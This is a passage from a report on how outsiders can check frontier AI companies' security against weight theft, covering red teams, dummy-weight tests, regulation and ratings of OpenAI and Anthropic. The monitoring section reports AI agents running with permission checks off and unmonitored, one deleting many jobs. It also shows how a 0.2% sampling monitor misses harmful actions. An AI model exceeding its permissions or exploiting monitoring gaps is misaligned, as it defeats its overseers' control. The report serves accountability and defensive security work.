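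Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has broken into a certain company, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about a break-in if there was one (both figures are invented). If nobody has heard of a break-in, the chance that there was one is still 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%. If the public heard about 90% of break-ins, the chance would be about 4%. The value of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on the company's ability to detect intruders and its willingness to report them.

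A list of security measures is also weak evidence, because it shows effort but not whether the measures would stop an attacker. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights, it described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and a rule that computers may run only approved programs. That description doesn't show how well the controls work. A former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that could have let a state steal the company's weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Someone had already reported one of them on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the company had not addressed it, so a checklist that gave OpenAI credit for having a place to report flaws would have missed the problem.

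### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | What the company knows and admits | Problems it hasn't noticed or won't mention |
| Certification | That an auditor found the stated measures in place | Whether they would stop a capable attacker |
| Penetration test | That particular flaws exist | Whether there are others |
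| Red team with inside access | How far an intruder gets once the first defences fail | What a larger or more patient team could do |
| Attempt to remove dummy weights | Whether a file that large can leave, and how soon anyone notices | Theft of ideas, and tampering |
| Continuous monitoring | What happened on the systems it covers | What happened everywhere else |
| Hardware attestation | Which code a particular chip is running | Whether that code is safe, and where other copies of the weights are |

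Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public self-assessments, but they also show the method's main weakness, which is that a company can't report a gap it doesn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from its human-feedback suppliers, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic's February report, written during this period, rated the relevant risk "very low", and the company later had to correct it. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a correction as uncommon.

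One form of certification is the SOC 2 report, which many business customers ask for. An outside accounting firm examines the company's own description of its controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. These audits are good at finding forgotten accounts and skipped reviews. But the auditor doesn't try to steal anything, and the company largely decides which systems the auditor looks at.

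Penetration testers try to break in, usually for a few weeks and within agreed limits. A bug bounty invites anyone to look for flaws and pays for each one found. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that a bug-hunting effort used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems also began under a disclosure programme. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. RAND calls an attack infeasible if it has at most a 20% chance of success. To show this with 95% confidence, 14 independent attempts by people as skilled as the attacker would all have to fail (0.8^14 is about 4%).

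Red teams with inside access assume that an attacker has already got past the first defences. DARPA tested the helicopter this way. At an AI company, the team might start with an ordinary employee's laptop, then with an administrator's login, then with control of the serving software. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has patched some of them, but a larger team would probably find more.

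### Trying to steal a worthless file

The most direct test is to let a red team try to steal dummy weights. The company creates a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, and stores and protects it in exactly the same way. The red team succeeds if it copies enough of the file to an outside computer. RAND advises treating a tenth of the weights as enough, so for the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, 200 gigabytes would count as a theft.

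Most of the staff who watch for intruders should not know when the test will happen, so that it also measures how quickly they react. If copying that much data takes 23 days, as on the slow link in that example, an alarm on the third day would leave time to stop it. If copying takes three minutes, the alarm would have to stop the transfer automatically.

The test is easy to spoil. If the dummy file is kept only in a storage system, the test doesn't cover the machines that answer customers' questions, which hold the real weights in readable form. A company may also be tempted to protect the dummy better than the older copies of its real models.

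### Monitoring with gaps

Tests cover a few weeks of the year, and monitoring is supposed to cover the rest. The value of monitoring depends on how much activity the monitor reads. Anthropic's automated monitor read 25% of the most consequential actions by its internal coding agents but only 0.2% of certain other traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a run contains ten harmful exchanges, a monitor that samples each exchange independently at that rate has only about a 2% chance of reading at least one of them.

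AI agents on one of Anthropic's most sensitive clusters ran with permission checks switched off and outside the automated monitoring. One agent deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company also learned from an outside tip, rather than an alarm, that contractors had obtained a key that could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

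A company should publish what share of its sensitive systems it monitors, along with how many alarms it investigated, because a small number of alarms can mean either that little went wrong or that monitoring covered only a small part of those systems.

Attestation could let an outsider check a chip's software every day without entering the building. But it covers only the machines the company presents. If somebody has left another copy of the weights on an unlisted server, the weights can still be easy to steal even if every attestation is valid.

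### What makes a test informative

Two testers working for two weeks put in four person-weeks. RAND's OC3 attacker, with ten people working for perhaps three months, would put in about 130 person-weeks, and an OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, would put in 5,200. If a company claims it can withstand states on the basis of the two-week test, it is relying on less than a thousandth of the effort that an OC4 operation would put in.

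Giving a red team access can make up for much of the difference between its resources and a state's. A state might spend months finding a zero-day that gives it control of one server. The company can give the red team control of that server with almost no effort, then see what the team can do from there. It can also hand over source code, network plans and the login of a cooperative employee. Such access also lets the team test each layer of defence separately, as RAND recommends.

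The independence of an outside review depends mostly on who sets its limits. OpenAI set the limits for the review of the Hugging Face break-in, so the review couldn't establish what had happened in May and June. Assessors should be able to choose their own targets, report directly to the board and publish their conclusions once the company has had time to fix the flaws, and their pay should not depend on what they find.

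A company can publish many details of a security test without helping attackers, including how many people took part and for how long, what access they started with, which methods the rules excluded, how far they got, and how many of the serious flaws remain open. Without these facts, readers who are told that "an independent red team tested our systems" can't judge how thorough the test was.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

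On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report. The Israeli news article *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) gives the same range.

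*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has studied security at both companies, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen wants them to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, and thinks they need classified threat assessments from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

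Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but it doesn't show the rating is too low, since an assessor without access can miss flaws as well as defences. The accounts of the article include no reply from OpenAI.

Anthropic's August report is better evidence, because the company had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's protection is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop such attackers yet. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as gangs, so Anthropic's description seems to support Rosen's phrase "not even fully".

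Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As it makes a model's abilities harder to copy in other ways, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's model weights are no more secure than the data centres that hold them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, apparently including those at its own data-centre providers. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how one reads its policy. The general argument is sound as long as providers' staff can access unencrypted weights, and an assessment limited to Anthropic's own offices would miss the problem.

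The August report lists ten controls for the weights, but Anthropic removed the caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six. Hiding the caveats from attackers makes sense, but it also means readers can't fully rely on any of the ten controls unless someone independent has read the complete version. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review and had not used it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment chapter by Claude, which can find errors but isn't independent of the company that trained it.

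Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plans for a "disinterested" outside reviewer once its models can automate AI research. It also recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry at that point, but doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 alone. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing development, but it is less convincing about security, because better protection makes Anthropic's weights safer whatever its rivals do.

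### What is known about other developers

OpenAI publishes less about its security than Anthropic does, so outsiders have less to check. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra protection for models with "critical" capabilities, even during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of that protection vague or missing. Those details have mattered more since September, when OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

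Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities, but a recommendation doesn't show which level the company has reached. Accounts of the Financial Times article give no ratings for Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Older evidence is too general to show how secure each company is. The advisory firm Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and told The Washington Times (2024) that some security assessments were "totally untethered to reality". It refused to say which companies it meant, to protect its sources.

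Developers that publish their weights don't have to prevent the theft of those models. They still have to protect unreleased models and make sure nobody tampers with a model before millions of people download it.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main security duty | Who can check | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate protection of the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
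| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, the main duties from December 2027 | Secure products, repairs, and reports of exploited flaws | National market authorities | Information about repaired flaws |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | The attorney general, who can sue | The plan, with redactions |
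| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A similar plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office | The plan, with redactions |
| NIST's control overlays | In preparation, with final versions planned for 2027 | None, because they are guidance | Whoever chooses to use them | The guidance itself |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. A developer that signs must specify which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then choose suitable measures. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final code lets the developer define its own goal, which brings back the problem RAND's scale was meant to solve. The code is stricter about incidents, requiring a developer to tell the AI Office about a serious breach, such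 as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But testing a model through its interface shows little about who can enter the data centre. Documents can also make defences look better than they are. METR (2025) offers a free template with headings for security measures, their effectiveness and outside assessors. The template can keep a company from forgetting something important, but a company could fill in every heading without anyone testing its defences by attacking them.

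The Cyber Resilience Act covers the products that AI systems are built from more than it covers AI companies. It applies to software and devices sold in the EU, whose makers must, among other things, keep a software bill of materials and supply security updates. Since September 2026, makers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most makers may assess their own products, but some important ones, such as the software that runs virtual machines, will generally need an outside assessor. Online services sold on their own mostly fall outside the act, as does open-source software that nobody sells. An AI company may therefore get more secure products from its commercial suppliers, while many of the thousands of free packages it uses are no more secure than before.

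SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and California can penalise them for not following their plan. This gives a public promise some legal force, but the law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so they might never report that a state had quietly copied a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of running the $10-million-a-day training cluster in the earlier example for three hours.

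New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state sends inspectors to test AI developers' security.

The NIST overlays adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI. In its January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned an overview and four further volumes, including one for AI developers. The outline's examples are systems that predict machine failures and systems that screen job applicants. Its candidate controls include least privilege, penetration testing and preventing data from leaving. But NIST assumed that a breach would do "moderate" harm, the government's category for serious damage, below severe or catastrophic damage. That assumption suits a tool that screens applicants much better than a model that a foreign state would spend $10 million to steal. NIST said it would revisit the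 assumption.

### Assessors with something to sell

The people who write AI security standards often have an interest in how companies apply them. One example is Irregular's chief executive, who co-wrote RAND's scale. RAND also thanks Jason Clinton and Anne Neuberger for contributing ideas to the 2024 report. Clinton is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which others now judge by RAND's scale, and Neuberger has publicly criticised Anthropic's efforts. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the report.

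None of this shows that the scale is wrong. Few people understand both AI companies and state espionage, and a standard written without them would probably be worse. A firm that sells security tests gains from a standard that requires many of them, but it is also more likely to be rehired if its verdicts are mild. The result could be a demanding standard with lenient assessments, in which case a pass would look reassuring but be weak evidence of security.

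Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI security, choose the assessor, and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. A second assessor could repeat a small part of each test to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Strict separation may be impractical at first because so few people are qualified to do this work, but companies can already disclose what else they buy from their assessors.

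### Questions for the company

A company with a real security programme should be able to answer these questions with dates and numbers, at least in confidence to a regulator or an independent reviewer.

- Which class of attacker should the defences stop, and who has tried to attack them with comparable skill and access?
- When did a red team last try to remove dummy weights, how much did it get out, and how long did it take anyone to notice?
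- Which systems, suppliers and methods did the last test exclude, and who decided that?
- How many serious findings are more than 90 days old and still open?
- Where is every copy of the weights, including those in rented data centres, and which of them does nobody monitor?
- Who outside the company has read the unredacted security report, and can they publish their disagreements?
- What else does the company buy from its assessors?
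- When did a security problem last delay a training run or a release?
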